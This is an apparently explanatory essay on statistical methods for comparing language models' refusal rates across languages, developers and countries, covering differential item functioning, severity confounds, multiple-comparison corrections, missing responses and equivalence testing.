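A question shows differential item functioning if its results still differ between two groups after the analysis adjusts for the general difference between them. Suppose models refuse 20% of typical questions in English and 30% in Korean, so the odds of refusal are 1.7 times as high in Korean. If they refuse the question about the sea 5% of the time in English, the same factor would predict about 8% in Korean. An actual rate of 60% would show that something about this question had changed.

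Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied this approach to refusals. They put 315 harmful requests in ten languages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, ten times each. Their 61 test-takers were really 16 models at different settings, and they produced about 1.9 million responses. The researchers modelled the log-odds of a safe refusal as:

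α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]

- θ_j is the general caution of model j, and δ_jL is how that caution changes in language L.
- β_i is how hard it is to get a refusal to request i.
- γ_L is the general effect of the language.
- τ_iL is what remains for one request in one language, which is the differential item functioning.
- α_i is how sharply the request separates cautious models from less cautious ones.

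A positive τ means that models refuse a request less often in that language than the other terms predict. In Javanese, 44% of the requests were less likely to be refused than in English, even after adjusting for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the extreme cases. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the tone had shifted, for example by making the request seem less threatening or less specific. Because the sample is small, the researchers treat culture as a plausible but unconfirmed cause.

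These methods need anchors, which are questions that work the same way in every language, to set a common scale. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests whose results differed least between languages. That works if most requests are unaffected, but a test about Chinese politics might contain only questions that are more sensitive in Chinese. The analysis would then attribute the shared increase in refusals to the language as a whole and flag none of the questions. Anchors for such a test should include ordinary questions on other subjects.

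Even maths questions don't keep the same difficulty when translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, compared the results of 102 models on 250 school maths questions in 11 languages. They ranked the questions by difficulty in each language and found that the rankings' similarity was 0.54, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). In a second test, the rankings were more similar for science and medicine than for subjects such as business and the humanities, so the difficulty of political questions may well vary more between languages than that of maths questions.

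Comparing groups of models can cause the same problem as comparing languages. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores on 398 harmful requests and found that the two developers' models still differed on 13 of them. When they scored direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one difference remained, apparently because the single score had mixed several kinds of behaviour. But using separate scores can also hide real differences between developers, so the result doesn't show that there were none. A study that matches Chinese and American models on one overall refusal score could have the same problem.

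Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes this dispute in research on human surveys. The political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict requirements, while Meuleman and others argue that ignoring them distorts conclusions. One widely used index of human values fails the strict test. In support of strict requirements, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that translating a questionnaire item can shift a model's score by 5% to 20%.

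A study can conclude that a model is more cautious in Korean than in English only if its questions measure caution the same way in both languages, a property called invariance. Researchers who draw this conclusion should test for questions with unusual refusal patterns and show the result with and without them. Invariance isn't needed to report only that Korean speakers get more refusals than English speakers on a given list of questions.

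### Differences in age, size and severity

Developers change how often their models refuse, so a difference between a 2024 Chinese model and a 2026 American one may reflect age as well as country. Differences in size can also distort the comparison. When Liu and colleagues counted a small open-weight Qwen model as a fifth Chinese model, their estimate fell from 18.4 points to 13.1. The remedy is to compare several models from each country that are similar in age and size. If all the small models are Chinese, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of size from that of country.

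Unequal severity can create an apparent sensitivity to politics. Suppose two models respond only to how harmful a request is:

| | Moderately harmful requests | Very harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious model | 60% refused | 95% refused |
| Less cautious model | 40% refused | 90% refused |

If the political requests are moderately harmful and the others very harmful, the models' refusal rates differ by 20 points on the political requests and 5 points on the others. The difference-in-differences is 15 points, even though neither model's refusals depend on whether a request is political.

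Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on a measure of harmfulness, but they matched the sets as a whole instead of pairing individual requests. The American models still refused 94% of the non-political requests but only 65% of the political ones, so they may have treated the political set as less harmful. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem.

### Many comparisons

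Ten models and ten jurisdictions give 100 combinations. If a researcher tests each for an unusual refusal rate and no real differences exist, about five will fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Reporting only the most striking ones would make chance results look like real differences. The Oversight Board published the pairs of models and jurisdictions with the most and least favourable opinions, but warned that the samples were small.

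The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false positive but misses many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The researcher sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / n, and reports the first k results as significant.

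Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, four results look significant. Their Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the first three pass. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 for every test, so only the first passes.

Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to look for questions that change between languages. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets with no difference between developers, recorded the largest difference in each, and used the 95th percentile of these differences as their cut-off. Both approaches work only if researchers count every test they ran, including unpublished ones.

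### Discarded responses

The Oversight Board lost 476 of its 14,000 planned responses and attributed the losses to technical failures, such as limits on how many requests a service accepts. It had turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, and it found no statistically significant pattern in the failures.

Researchers can check how much missing responses could matter by calculating the refusal rate twice, counting all of them as refusals and then none. The Board's design included 2,000 requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions. If 3.4% of these failed, the same share as overall, about 68 responses are missing. The refusal rate of 34% could then be as low as 33% or as high as 36%, a change far too small to explain the gap from the 14% for permissive jurisdictions. But if all 476 failures were in this group, the range would be much wider, so a study should report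 where its failures occurred.

Dropping models that refuse can be worse than dropping single responses. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) places models on a map of cultural values according to their answers to survey questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every wording, so the researchers couldn't place it. A comparison of only the mapped models would leave out Llama because of its refusals. Researchers should at least report how many models from each country they excluded and why.

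### "No significant difference" is not equality

A non-significant result in the Oversight Board's check on its failures doesn't prove that they had no pattern, because a small or noisy study can miss a large difference. Liu and colleagues' p-value of 0.243, for example, doesn't show that Chinese and American models are equally sensitive to politics. With eight models, the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

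To show that two rates are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether they can rule out a larger one in either direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether Chinese models treat foreign and fictional places alike. The refusal rates were 24.0% and 28.5%, a difference of 4.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. The 90% interval, about 1.2 to 7.8 points, is within their 10-point margin, and the p-value for equivalence is 0.004.

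Their own regression finds that the 4.5-point difference between the two settings is significantly different from zero, so they are also wrong to call the settings "statistically indistinguishable". A real difference can still be too small to matter, depending on the margin. With a margin of 5 points the test would fail, so researchers should choose the margin before they see the data.

The Oversight Board's finding of no significant difference for violent content should also be interpreted with care. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points might well find the refusal rates equivalent, but mainly because the models refused more than 90% of these requests for both groups of jurisdictions. The models might still treat the jurisdictions differently when the requests are milder.

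### A country is not a single cause

A developer's country determines which laws it follows and affects which text it collects, which customers it serves and what its rivals do. Because all of these factors differ between China and the United States, comparing Chinese and American models can't show which of them causes a gap in refusals. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues claim that it can.

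Models from one country also differ from each other. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures and measured how positive the descriptions were. They found differences between regions, but also significant differences among the American models on progressive values. The Chinese models were divided between those aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic ones, which suggests that the market a company serves matters as well as its home country.

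Testing more Chinese models gives a better estimate of how Chinese models behave, but not of how much Chinese law contributes. All of them come from one country, so for a claim about the effect of national law, the sample size is still one. Researchers could get closer to a cause in several ways:

- They could compare one company's products for domestic and foreign users, which keeps the developer the same.
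- They could compare companies in one country that have different customers but the same legal duties.
- They could include several countries with similar laws but different languages and markets.
- They could test models before and after a law takes effect, alongside models that the law doesn't cover.

Researchers could use the last approach in Russia, where requirements for national and sovereign models take effect on 1 March 2027. They could test Russian models now and repeat the same questions after that date, with models from other countries for comparison. If refusals rose only in the Russian models, the law would be a more plausible cause. But companies may comply early, and a new model version or a political crisis could coincide with the change. Several rounds of testing before March would help show whether refusals were already rising.
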